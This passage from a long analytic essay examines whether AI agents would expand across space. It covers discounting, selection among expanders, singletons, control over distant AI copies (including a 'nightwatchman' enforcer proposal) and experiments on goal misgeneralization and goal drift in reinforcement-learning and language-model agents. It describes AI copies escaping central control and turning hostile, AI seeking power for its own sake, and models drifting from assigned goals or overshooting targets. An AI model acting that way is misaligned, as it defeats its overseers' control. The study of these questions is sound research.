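Whether this happens could depend on how the goal refers to the place it protects. If the goal is to keep *the Earth* safe, and every probe carries a faithful copy of it, a colony near $R_1$ has no reason to expand further. If the goal is to keep *my home* safe, every colony that adopts it has a new home to protect and new surroundings to harvest. Agents with these two goals might behave identically until they founded colonies.

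Olson's earlier paper, *Long-term consequences of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016), cites Omohundro's argument about resource acquisition as a reason to expect a generic superintelligence to expand on a cosmic scale. The 2022 result complicates this reasoning by implying that usefulness to the founders explains only part of such an expansion, and only a small part at high speeds. The rest requires goals that give weight to distant outcomes, or colonies with their own reasons to expand.

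Cosmic expansion gives even an agent that wants every reachable galaxy little reason to hurry. The volume inside the horizon shrinks by only about one part in 5 billion each year, or about three galaxies. Ord estimates that a delay of a million years would lose only 0.02% of the total, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. Agents with rivals may still have strong reasons to rush.

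### If dark energy is fading

All of these limits assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating. Physicists attribute the acceleration to *dark energy*, and the standard model of cosmology treats its density as constant. The ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, $w$, is $-1$ if the density is constant. Ord explains that if $w$ lies between $-1$ and $-1/3$, the expansion still accelerates and the number of reachable galaxies is still finite. If $w$ rises above $-1/3$, the event horizon disappears.

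Recent observations suggest that this matters, because dark energy may be changing over time. *Cosmographic Footprints of Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) reports that data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a large galaxy survey, favor changing dark energy at 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which other data the team included. Physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, describes further support from a catalogue of exploding stars. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports that no single dataset seems to be responsible for the signal, although its strength varies with the choice of data and analysis.

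Clumps of matter could also make constant dark energy appear to change. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated universes that on average had constant dark energy but contained realistic clumps of matter. One of their 20 simulated observers inferred changing dark energy consistent with the survey's values. The effect was therefore uncommon in the simulations, though 20 observers is a small sample.

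If dark energy does fade to almost nothing, matter will dominate the universe again, as *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) describes in one of its three scenarios. The scale factor then grows as $t^{2/3}$, and the comoving distance light can cover grows as

$$\int \frac{dt}{t^{2/3}} \propto t^{1/3},$$

which has no upper limit. Every colony could eventually send a message home, and the returns for a local agent would no longer be exactly zero anywhere. They might still be tiny, because at great distances a signal would need about eight times as long to go twice as far. Ord adds that most matter may have decayed before anyone could reach the farthest galaxies.

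The data are far from establishing this. They suggest that $w$ is above $-1$ today, but the horizon disappears only if $w$ rises above $-1/3$ and stays there. It is a guess that a trend fitted to the past billions of years will continue. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) also mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse. All agents would then face a deadline, whatever their goals.

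### Why discounting does not stop expansion by itself

An agent may lose interest in expansion long before the horizon matters, because the benefits come too late. A *discount rate* is how much less an agent values a benefit for each year it is delayed. At 1% a year, a benefit in 100 years counts for a little over a third of the same benefit today, and one in 1,000 years for less than a twenty-thousandth.

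It might seem that any such agent must eventually stop expanding. The speed of light prevents its resources from growing exponentially for long, while the discount on future resources does grow exponentially. But Bostrom points out in a note to his 2012 paper that future *costs* shrink too. Suppose an agent plans to launch a probe $t$ years from now, at a cost $C$, and expects a benefit $B$ to arrive $T$ years after the launch. With a discount rate $r$, the plan's value today is

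$$e^{-rt}\left(B\,e^{-rT} - C\right).$$

The factor $e^{-rt}$ multiplies benefit and cost equally, so it can't turn a gain into a loss, even when $t$ is large and the factor is tiny. If one more probe is worth launching now, an equally good one will be worth launching in 100 million years.

Bostrom adds that this holds "modulo a constant factor". That factor includes $e^{-rT}$, the discount for the delay between paying the cost and receiving the benefit, and over interstellar distances it can decide everything. The probe is worth launching only if

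$$T < \frac{\ln(B/C)}{r}.$$

Bostrom gives no worked example, and the sums from here on are illustrative arithmetic, not his or Olson's. Let the benefit be a million times the cost, which is extremely generous, and let the discount rate be 1% a year. The benefit must then arrive within

$$\frac{\ln(1{,}000{,}000)}{0.01} \approx 1{,}380 \text{ years}.$$

If the benefit has to come home, the probe must travel out and something must travel back. Even if both move at the speed of light, the agent can't profit from anything more than about 690 light-years away. If the probe moves at half light speed and only a signal returns, the limit is 460 light-years. Making the benefit a *trillion* times the cost merely doubles these distances, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the ratio. The discount rate matters much more:

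| Yearly discount rate | Longest delay worth accepting | Farthest source of benefits for home |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,380 years | 690 light-years |
| 0.1% | 13,800 years | 6,900 light-years |
| 0.01% | 138,000 years | 69,000 light-years |

A local agent with a 1% annual discount rate might collect resources from many nearby stars and ignore the rest of the Galaxy. The event horizon would be its main constraint only if that rate were below roughly one billionth.

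A location-neutral agent with the same 1% discount rate can expand much farther, because the benefit doesn't have to be brought home. Suppose the next star is 5 light-years away, a probe gets there in 50 years, and it needs another 50 to start making diamonds. Discounting reduces the benefit to about 37% of its original size, which hardly matters when the benefit is a million times what the agent gives up to get it. Once the new colony is running, the same reasoning favors expanding to the next star. The agent can cross the whole Galaxy in short hops, each of which recoups the resources spent on it within about a century.

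At a 1% annual discount rate, a direct trip to the galaxy NGC 300 at almost the speed of light would be worthwhile only if it returned about $10^{26{,}000}$ times the resources spent on it. No galaxy contains nearly that much of any resource. The agent would be confined to its own galaxy unless it could stop along the way, for example at the stray stars that Ord mentions as possible way points between galaxies.

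Discounting also makes an agent easier to bargain with, even when it doesn't stop the agent from expanding. Suppose a location-neutral agent acquires resources at a rate that grows with the square of time, as it would if it spread in all directions through evenly filled space. At a 1% discount rate, about 99% of the total present value comes from what it acquires in the first 840 years. Left alone, it would keep expanding for millions of years, but it would give up everything after the first 840 in exchange for roughly 1% more before then.

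### Discounting by subjective time

These examples discount by calendar years, but an artificial mind might discount by subjective time. For a mind sped up a million times, 1,380 subjective years pass in about 12 hours. At the same 1% rate per subjective year, the agent would refuse any investment that took longer than those 12 hours to return the same million-fold benefit.

At the speed of light, a 12-hour round trip reaches about 6 light-hours from home, a little beyond Neptune. If probes travel at a tenth of light speed and send a signal back, the limit is about 1.1 light-hours, not quite as far as Saturn, even if the machinery is useful the moment it arrives. Short hops wouldn't help a location-neutral agent either, because even the nearest star is far outside this limit.

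If only subjective time counts, a software mind can avoid this limit by hibernating. It can launch a probe and wake up when the benefit arrives, having experienced no delay. The 12-hour limit applies only to an agent that stays awake or can't safely stop.

Nobody knows what discount rates advanced AI agents will have, or whether they will discount at all. Bostrom lists a very high discount rate as one reason a singleton might not develop a technology, so he doesn't assume that every superintelligence would be patient. Impatience may be part of what an agent wants, and under the orthogonality thesis, an agent with any level of intelligence could be impatient.

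An agent may also discount future benefits because it might not survive to enjoy them. A 1% chance of destruction each year has the same mathematical effect as 1% annual impatience, but the agent could respond to the risk by expanding. If its final goal can survive in distant colonies, expansion lowers the risk and therefore the discount rate, so each new settlement makes the next, more distant one more attractive.

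## Competition between agents and loss of control over distant copies

If there are many agents, the few that expand could end up with most of the territory, so what any single agent would choose may matter little. Competition also gives an agent rivals to guard against, which may include copies of itself that it sent out long ago.

### One expander among many

Suppose 1,000 agents each hold one star system, and 999 of them are content to stay where they are. The last one settles outwards in all directions at an average of 1% of the speed of light. At the density of stars near the Sun, about one per 250 cubic light-years, this one agent would hold about 17,000 systems after 10,000 years, or 94% of all settled systems.

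This is the *selection argument*. If it is right, an argument that most possible minds would stay at home must be extremely strong to change our estimate of how much of space they eventually settle. With the 1,000 agents deciding independently, the chance that any of them leaves stays below 1% only if each agent's chance of leaving is below about one in 100,000.

*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that very fast minds will turn inwards and that signal delays will split them into a huge number of separate cultures. One commenter replied in 2011 that the second prediction undermines the first, because if each of the Earth's 126 billion acres had its own isolated culture, it would be surprising if none ever went to the stars.

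Another participant answered that AIs would gain more by growing at home, where their population might double every few years, while a starship would need hundreds of years to settle one system. The reply was that physical limits will soon stop this doubling, and by then whoever colonised first will have a lead that nobody can close.

The weak point of the selection argument is its assumption that agents decide independently whether to expand. Agents produced by the same training process, or subject to the same enforceable law, might all refrain from expanding for the same reason.

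### Which colonists win

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) uses economic theory to work out what the winners of such a race would be like. In its model, a *seed* lands at an *oasis*, such as a star system, grows a colony there and sends out more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, because nobody can enforce a claim to a place they haven't reached. Colonies differ in what they value, or their values can change, and each can act independently.

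Let $R$ be the resources a colony has built up when it launches, $C$ the cost of one seed, and $A$ the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. At the frontier, where every oasis is still empty, a colony can expect

$$G = \frac{R}{C\,A}$$

surviving offspring. Staying longer at the oasis raises $R$ but delays the next generation, and flying farther raises $A$. If each generation lands a distance $x$ beyond the last one and a time $T$ later, the frontier moves at the speed $x/T$. Selection favours the colonists who make $x/T$ as large as possible without dying out, which means keeping $G$ at 1 or more.

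At the fastest speed colonists can sustain, an average of exactly one seed from each colony survives ($G = 1$). If two survived, some colonists could pull ahead of the rest by leaving a little earlier or flying a little farther and accepting fewer survivors. So a colony may launch an enormous number of seeds for one to survive, which makes sturdier seeds extremely valuable. If one in a trillion ordinary seeds survives a trip and the risk per light-year is constant, halving that risk lets one in a million survive, so each sturdier seed is worth a million ordinary ones.

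Hanson's winners are also patient. They discount any return that falls behind the frontier, but they will wait as long as necessary for one that keeps up. Competition might therefore weed out many of the impatient agents that would otherwise stop expanding early. Where Hanson can prove a result about timing, colonists shouldn't launch until growth at home begins to slow. This fits both sides of the LessWrong exchange, because it makes fast growth at home a reason to leave later.

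However, the winners in this model don't end up *holding* most resources. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. They use whatever supports rapid growth, ignore slow projects such as collecting most of a star's light, and move on. Few remain far behind the frontier, and those that do are hurrying to catch up. Slower colonists with different preferences could follow and live on what is left. If they travelled at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, they would have reached less than half of its volume, since $0.79^3 \approx 0.49$. The expander in the first example gets its 94% only because it stays and keeps what it settles.

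Hanson says he has not carefully modelled these slower waves, or the possibility that colonies coordinate and recognise property rights. He also leaves out colonists' attitudes to risk.

### Does selection favour expansion for its own sake?

In Hanson's equations, a colony's value is the expected number of its successful offspring multiplied by the value of each. The equations have no term for anything else the colonists might do with the places they settle, so expansion is in effect their final goal. Hanson expects selection to produce colonists who primarily value "whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge".

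Competition selects agents for their behaviour, and very different goals can lead to the same behaviour. An agent that wants diamonds can settle galaxies as fast as it can, and start making diamonds only when there is no more territory to win. It has the same reason to hurry as an agent that values territory for its own sake, because it can't make diamonds in galaxies that others take. The only extra thing it has to carry is its goal. A self-copying probe already needs a vast amount of software and data to navigate, mine and build. Instructions about what to do afterwards might add a billionth to that, or the probe could carry an instruction to obey orders that arrive later.

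Even a tiny handicap can matter over cosmic distances, though. Suppose the two agents start a distance $d$ apart, the diamond agent is slower by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, and every place goes to whoever gets there first. If both travel in straight lines, the diamond agent ends up with a sphere whose radius is about

$$\frac{d}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the two agents start 10 light-years apart and travel at nearly the speed of light. If the diamond agent is slower by one part in a trillion, the region it can reach first is a sphere with a radius of 5 trillion light-years. That is about 300 times the distance to the cosmic event horizon, so the diamond agent gets almost exactly half of everything within reach. If it is slower by one part in a billion, the radius is 5 billion light-years and its share falls to about 3%. In a universe without a horizon, the faster agent would eventually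 surround the slower one, however small the difference in speed.

These figures assume a race without random delays. A handicap of one billionth leaves the diamond agent only 10 light-years behind after a journey of 10 billion light-years, and a single bad landing could delay either agent by more than that. With a handicap this small, luck would probably decide which agent gets each galaxy, and the diamond agent could still expect close to half of them. A handicap of 1% would put it 100 million light-years behind, which luck is much less likely to make up.

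So the diamond agent loses the race when its goal noticeably slows its expansion, which could happen if its probes have to carry living people, avoid inhabited planets, or make diamonds at every stop. It also gains little if the race uses up what it wanted. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, warns that racing colonists might burn much of what they capture to push probes closer to the speed of light. Forethought is unsure how large this waste would be, since it may not be feasible to harvest most of a star's energy quickly. The last galaxies to be settled should largely escape it, because their owners will have no further territory to race for.

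An agent with local goals stops expanding where benefits can no longer return home, which leaves everything farther out to others. Competition therefore puts such agents at a strong disadvantage, but it puts agents that want territory purely as a means at only a weak disadvantage, if any.

The diamond agent also risks losing its goal as it spreads. During the race, wanting diamonds has no effect on how fast a colony expands, so selection does not preserve that goal. A colony that loses it by accident will expand just as well as before, and so will its descendants. Whether the goal survives until it is time to make diamonds depends on how reliably each generation copies it.

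### Would machines lose the urge to expand?

Ćirković thinks this reasoning applies biological assumptions to postbiological agents. He argues that filling every available niche is a consequence of natural selection, not an intrinsic property of life or intelligence. Minds with no genes to pass on, no young to protect and no competitors for food would lose the motives that led humans to spread across the Earth. He finds it inconsistent to explain human ambitions by evolution and still expect machines to keep them. He also says nobody has shown that civilisations colonise other galaxies in more than a vanishingly small subset of possible histories.

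This is a good argument against assuming that machines would *like* expanding, but a much weaker argument that they wouldn't expand, because selection can act on anything, biological or not, that copies itself, as long as the copies inherit differences that affect how many further copies are made. Software can copy itself very easily, as Ćirković himself notes about digital minds. Hanson's later essay *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* predicts that natural selection will work much faster once artificial life dominates. Even if expansion occurs in only a tiny subset of possible histories, we can infer little from that about how much territory the few expanders would take.

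Ćirković could instead deny that the conditions will hold. He suggests that other mechanisms might dominate, such as the inheritance of acquired traits or random drift. Inheritance of acquired traits wouldn't help his case, since a trait that leads to more copies spreads however its first owner acquired it. Random drift can outweigh selection, but only if agents that expand have little advantage over agents that stay at home. The example of the 1,000 agents suggests that their advantage would be very large.

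His other suggestion is more promising. He thinks the burning of the cosmic commons that Hanson describes is so wasteful that an advanced civilisation would foresee it and commit early to another path. More efficient neighbours might also contain anyone who tried to build an empire. Both possibilities depend on agents acting together. Hanson (2008) agrees that how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era will decide whether the future belongs to those who grab resources or to those who disturb little.

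### Why a singleton escapes the argument

A singleton is the extreme case of coordination, in which one agent decides who may launch a probe. No other agent can overtake it, and its own final goals determine how far expansion goes. It can also take its time, because a delay that could ruin an agent in a race would do a singleton very little harm.

The selection argument applies again once any group escapes central control. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects a strong world government to be tempted to ban interstellar colonisation, because independent colonies could escape its rules on population, economic competition and changes in values. But a single group of descendants that escaped and kept expanding could defeat the ban, even if every other attempt were stopped. The ban would also leave the civilisation at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expanding one. Hanson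 thinks such a meeting might be a billion years away, too distant to matter much beside more immediate concerns.

A singleton that expands faces a similar problem with its own colonies. They start out as parts of a single order, but each soon has to make its own decisions and can build more probes. If the colonies begin to differ and the centre can't correct them, the conditions for selection return.

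### Copies that become rivals

A forum question, *Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion*, argues that the difficulty of controlling distant agents is a reason to stay small. It imagines a superintelligent "Ruler" that controls its home civilisation. To run anything far away, the Ruler must give a local agent some freedom, and more as the distance and complexity grow. An agent capable of managing a solar system may also be capable of building something smarter than itself. An enemy could jam the Ruler's messages in a crisis, when the agent most needed instructions. Since expansion would risk everything and might achieve almost nothing for hundreds of millions of years, the writer concludes that the Ruler would by default stay at home and stop everyone else from leaving.

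A colony can turn against its founder even if the original copy had no faults. The colony may learn things that change how it understands its goal, or come to apply the words "my home" to its new surroundings. According to the forum question, even copies with the same goal can clash, because each acts on its own information. For example, two diamond makers may sincerely disagree about which of them would make better use of a shared fuel supply.

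The founder would also be late to learn what distant copies had done. Forethought cites an observation that historical empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, but a message from the nearest star takes about 17 times that long. Forethought notes that if an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to hear of it and prepare a response, and each might prefer to leave the response to others. Olson's most distant colonies could do anything without home ever observing it. An article in Nautilus, based on ideas from evolutionary biology and international relations, argues that colonising the universe could raise the probability of human annihilation.

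How much this should deter an agent depends on what it wants. Let the value of its home be 1. A loyal colony adds $b$, a hostile one destroys $L$, and the colony turns hostile with probability $q$. Without other rivals, founding it is worthwhile if

$$(1-q)\,b > q\,L.$$

Suppose a hostile colony would destroy the home completely, so that $L = 1$. If a distant colony might improve matters at home by a thousandth, an agent with a local goal should found it only if the risk of hostility is below about 0.1%. An agent with a location-neutral goal may value a second star system as much as the first, and could then accept a risk of nearly 50%. It also loses little if the colony merely changes its mind and keeps to itself, because the system would otherwise have stayed empty. It should become more cautious as it acquires more systems, unless they are so easy to defend that one hostile colony can't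 threaten the others.

Other rivals change the calculation for both agents. If having the colony lowers the chance that an outsider destroys the home by $s$, the condition becomes

$$(1-q)\,b + s\,L > q\,L.$$

A local agent that faces a 1% risk of betrayal should now found the colony if that reduces the outside threat by more than about 0.9 percentage points. So an agent that fears its own copies might still settle a defensive belt around its home, but a singleton with no sign of anyone else nearby would have much less reason to.

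### Copying a goal reliably

Plain copying errors are probably the easiest part of the problem to solve. Computers can compare several stored copies and repair the differences. If a probe also checks its goal file against a 256-bit fingerprint, a short code calculated from the original, random damage has about a 1 in $10^{77}$ chance of going undetected. Living things have no comparable safeguard, so comparisons with biological mutation overstate how fast an artificial agent's goals would drift by accident.

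Even a perfect copy of the file doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. An agent that learns will apply old instructions to situations nobody foresaw, and two colonies may apply them differently. Deliberate tampering is also harder to stop than random damage, since someone who can rewrite the goal may be able to replace the fingerprint too. A colony has reason to keep its final goals unchanged, which is one of Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals, but once a goal has changed, the colony has the same reason to protect the new one.

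The more colonies an agent has, the more reliable each one must be. With one colony in each of 20 billion galaxies, an agent that wants less than a 1% chance of even one failure must keep each colony's chance of failure below about one in two trillion.

Forethought proposes that every probe carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that enforces a narrow set of rules and has enough power to overrule everyone else in the colony. It would audit large industrial projects and let no probe leave without a nightwatchman of its own. The colonists could otherwise live as they liked. Forethought wrote this for human settlers, but a singleton could use the same arrangement to control its copies.

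If all the nightwatchmen are identical, one undiscovered bug affects every colony at once, but varying their designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed, and one may be enough to defeat the arrangement. The arrangement also fixes rules that may turn out to be bad, and making them easier to change makes them easier to corrupt. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow rules.

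The nightwatchmen have to be on board from the first dangerous launch, because a colony that has gone wrong might outrun or overpower any that arrive later. An agent without rivals can delay that launch until it trusts the design, but an agent in a race must either send probes it can't fully trust or let a rival's probes get there first.

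## Experiments on whether training turns a means into an end

Competition selects among agents by what they do, whatever their reasons, and training selects among a single agent's behaviors in a similar way. In *reinforcement learning*, a common way of training AI agents, a program tries out actions and an algorithm strengthens the ones that preceded a reward. If acquiring some resource nearly always comes before success, the algorithm strengthens the habit of acquiring it. The agent may then keep acquiring the resource even where it is useless. An instrumental goal would have become a final one, or at least the agent would behave as though it had.

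A hypothetical example shows why training might not prevent an agent from treating a means as an end. Suppose spare computing power helps with 95 of every 100 tasks. Acquiring it lowers the reward by 0.01 each time, and it adds 1 to the reward whenever it helps. Over 100 tasks, an agent that acquires it only when it helps earns 94.05, and an agent that always acquires it earns 94. The difference is small, and the second agent has a simpler rule to learn, so training could easily produce the second agent.

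### From money to power

The idea that a means can become an end is much older than AI. In *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill writes that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". He says people want it for what it buys, come to associate it with those things, and end up wanting it for itself. The wish to own money can even keep growing while the desires it could satisfy fade. Mill also argues that pleasure alone is desirable because people desire nothing else. The philosopher G. E. Moore objects in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, that wanting money for itself contradicts this argument. That is a problem for Mill's ethics, but it doesn't affect his observation that people come to want money for itself.

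Alex Turner, lead author on the 2021 theorem about power, made a similar argument about AI in a 2024 forum post under the name turntrout. He reasons that people will want AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably, so training will reinforce whatever behaviour achieves that. Many tasks involve seeking power, so training will repeatedly reinforce the AI for seeking power to complete them. His last premise is that there is "a decent chance" that the reinforced circuits prioritise gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit. He concludes that there is a decent chance that the AI will seek power for itself whenever it can.

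The first five premises give good reason to expect power-seeking behaviour. Nearly everything contentious is in the sixth, because an AI that wanted power only to complete its tasks would have taken the same actions and earned the same rewards. The sixth premise also conflates valuing power for its own sake with wanting to hold it oneself, though an AI might value power for its own sake and still want its user to hold it.

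In a comment on Turner's post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that the argument adds nothing to ordinary instrumental convergence. Turner had predicted that AI agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that in unfamiliar conditions they would seek power in ways that served no larger plan. Gwern thinks both are already true of language models and that a flexible instrumental reasoner would behave the same way. An agent that faces an unpredictable stream of tasks does well to keep some savings or buy slightly more computing power than it needs, even if it can't say what the surplus is for, much as people buy insurance. Gwern adds that every agent must at some point stop calculating and act, and that such actions can still serve a purpose, just as a muscle contraction does without any reasoning in the muscle.

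Turner's two predictions don't seem to separate the hypotheses. The hypotheses would predict different behavior toward a resource that the agent has every reason to believe it will never use. An agent that wants resources only as a means would give it up, just as someone who buys insurance only as a precaution will cancel the policy on a house they have sold, while an agent that wants resources for their own sake would keep it.

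### A test from animal research

An experimenter can make a resource useless for everything else the agent wants. The agent then takes another unit only if $w$, the value it places on the unit for its own sake, is greater than the cost $c$. If the agent treats the resource purely as a means, $w$ is zero, so it stops taking units whenever $c$ is above zero.

Psychologists have used a related method, *outcome devaluation*, since the 1980s. As *Place vs. Response Learning* explains, an animal first learns to do something for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, most commonly by pairing it with an injection that causes illness. Psychologists call the animal's behaviour goal-directed if it stops after this, and a habit if it continues.

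*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a gentler version. Mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before one test they could drink that flavour freely for 45 minutes, and before another they could drink a different flavour. The lever delivered nothing during either test, so the mice couldn't learn anything new by pressing it. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour the lever used to deliver.

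Repetition can turn a goal-directed action into a habit, according to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. In rat experiments reported in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, devaluing the food reduced lever-pressing after 16 training sessions but not after 31. It also made no difference after two or eight sessions, apparently because these rats had learned too little, as they pressed unfamiliar levers much as they pressed the one they had trained with. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if the devaluation is incomplete, people may keep working for an outcome they still want, and researchers may mistake this for habit.

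An AI agent that keeps collecting a useless resource doesn't necessarily have it as a final goal. It might be acting from habit, have learned too little to tell useful resources from useless ones, or suspect that the resource will be useful later. Habit is probably the hardest to rule out. One test is to move the resource somewhere the agent's usual movements don't reach. If the agent works out a new route and gives up something else it wants in order to get the resource, the resource looks much more like a goal.

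### Keys and chests

The clearest AI experiment of this kind is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a trained system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal other than the one its training was meant to give it. The agent in the experiment is a small neural network that controls a mouse in a maze. The mouse picks up any key it touches. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens, which uses up one key and earns the agent a reward. The agent earns nothing for picking up keys.

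The maze comes from a set of video games that generate a new layout for every level. Training covered 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The network's only input was the current screen, and it had no memory of earlier ones.

Levels in training had twice as many chests as keys. With $K$ keys and $C$ chests, the most chests the mouse can open is

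$$\min(K, C).$$

If there are 3 keys and 6 chests, every key is worth one reward, so an agent that mainly looks for keys does very well. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, such as 6 keys and 3 chests, where three of the keys are worth nothing.

The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, and its reward was much lower than in training. Langosco and colleagues describe this behaviour and plot the reward but give no figure for how often the agent hoarded keys. The detours also slightly reduced its time-discounted return. Each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 0.1%, so a 100-step detour for a useless key made the next chest worth about a tenth less.

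The surplus keys are comparable to the devalued food, and the agent still pursued them. It also found its way to them through mazes it had never seen, so it wasn't just repeating a fixed sequence of movements. Langosco and colleagues say it had learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than rewards.

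I doubt that the agent wanted to *own* keys. The top right corner of the screen displayed the keys it was already carrying, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. An agent that wanted to own as many keys as possible would have no reason to do this. A rule such as "move towards anything that looks like a key" fits the behaviour better.

Langosco and colleagues propose a way to distinguish goals from mechanical rules. They test whether an agent's path better fits the pursuit of some goal or a simple device with a fixed response to whatever is in front of it. On a plain grid, this method gave goal-seeking a probability of 99.99% when the path led competently to the wrong place, and about 7% when the path wandered. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in more complex environments, and they didn't apply it to the experiment with keys.

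Another of their experiments suggests that it may not always make sense to describe a trained network as having a single goal. They trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay beside a wall at the right end of a level. The part of the network that estimated how good each situation was gave the highest value to being next to the wall. But the part that chose actions had learned to keep moving right, and when they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times, leaving the position that the first part rated highest.

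In the same experiment, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. A few training levels with surplus keys might similarly have taught the mouse when to stop collecting them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the maze to make the comparison more exact. It defines a second reward function that gives points for keys as well as chests, so researchers can score an agent against both. On levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two functions favour similar behaviour, although the second favours collecting keys somewhat too early. On levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, they mostly favour different behaviour, because an agent that values keys for their own sake will make long detours to collect them all.

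A resource can also stop being useful partway through a task. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and shields protect it from attack. Once the monsters are gone, the shields are useless. At that point, an agent trained on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around, shifted somewhat from shields to apples, but less fully than an agent trained on long episodes. Training had given it a goal somewhere between wanting shields only for protection and wanting them for their own sake. An agent like this might collect too much of a resource without ignoring everything else.

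### Would a language model hoard keys?

Thorstad accepts that a simple agent trained on a game with keys and chests may come to want keys for their own sake. He thinks this is much less likely for a language model, whose training text covers nearly every area of human knowledge. He expects systems' goals to misgeneralize less often and less badly as they encounter more varied situations. When he suggested to GPT-4o that it collect keys without opening chests, the model replied that this would serve no purpose because the game gives points only for chests.

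This expectation is reasonable, since variety in training helped in the coin experiment. But a model can explain a mistake and still make it during a long task, so experiments that require models to act are more informative.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, looked for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which an AI comes to treat an instrumental goal, such as making money, as a permanent objective. They put four models from OpenAI and Anthropic in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the instructions told the model to reduce the emissions of the companies it invested in, but to pursue profit first as a means to that goal. Once the fund had grown past a set size, such as $5 billion, the model was supposed to switch to reducing emissions. This required it to check the fund's size, notice that the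 first phase was over, and replace its high-emission stocks with low-emission ones.

The experiments measured drift by comparing each run with one in which the model had pursued the main goal from the start. If the model put 80% of its available money into low-emission stocks in the comparison run and only 60% after a profit phase, its drift score was 0.2. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, though by very different amounts.

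A model that keeps pursuing profit after profit has served its purpose resembles Mill's miser, but the experiment can't show that training turned profit into a final goal, because nobody retrained the models during the simulation. A longer profit phase also adds more purchases of high-emission stocks to the model's record of the task, and Arike and colleagues found that models became more prone to continue such patterns as the record grew. A model that just failed to check the fund's size would also get a high score.

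The paper's other results are evidence against the models having a special liking for money. In separate runs, the models received news articles and emails from dissatisfied stakeholders, which were meant to push them away from their assigned goal but never instructed them to change it. When the instructions simply stated the goal, models assigned to maximise profit drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 towards cutting emissions, while models assigned to cut emissions drifted by only 0.25 to 0.37 towards profit. Firmer instructions to pursue nothing but the assigned goal reduced drift in both directions.

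### Targets that a model can overshoot

An agent with a satiable goal should stop once it has enough. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would do so. In the simplest task, the model had to keep one quantity close to a target. On each of 100 turns, it chose how much to consume. Consuming raised the quantity, and random changes pushed it up or down. Both models largely succeeded.

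With two independent quantities to regulate, both models often behaved sensibly for a while and then drove one quantity far beyond its target. In the most extreme run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose show, GPT-4o mini consumed a little more on nearly every turn, until one quantity was almost 11,000 above a target of 100. By then, a typical turn added about 325 points for consumption and subtracted about 110,000 in penalties. The model received both figures.

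The models also struggled to balance two open-ended objectives with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten available units into the first objective on every turn shown from the 11th to the 100th. By the end, ten units would have earned about seven times as much in the second objective as in the first, even before counting a large penalty for imbalance. A hint about the need for balance improved performance but didn't eliminate the problem.

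Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble runaway optimisers. The behaviour wasn't a sensible means of earning reward, since it lost far more reward than it gained, but it is doubtful that it reveals a final goal of consuming more. The task gave points for consumption, so the models may have followed that part of their instructions and neglected the rest. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer other possible explanations, including that the models copied their own recent answers or had learned a tendency to maximise when uncertain.

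A fishery-like task in the same set supports the copying explanation, at least for GPT-4o mini. The model harvested a renewable stock that stood at its maximum of 20, and by the task's formula it could have taken 5 units every turn without reducing the stock. In one run it took too little, cycling through 2, 3 and 4 units. A general appetite for resources wouldn't explain that, but a tendency to repeat earlier answers explains both taking too much and taking too little. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much in this task, which fits either explanation.

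Even if the cause is copying, the result makes it less certain that giving an AI a satiable goal would keep its demands modest. That works only if the AI continues to treat the goal as satiable. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published the data from all their runs but reported no overall failure rates. Both models date from 2024, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often current models would fail this way.

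### Taking resources to finish a job

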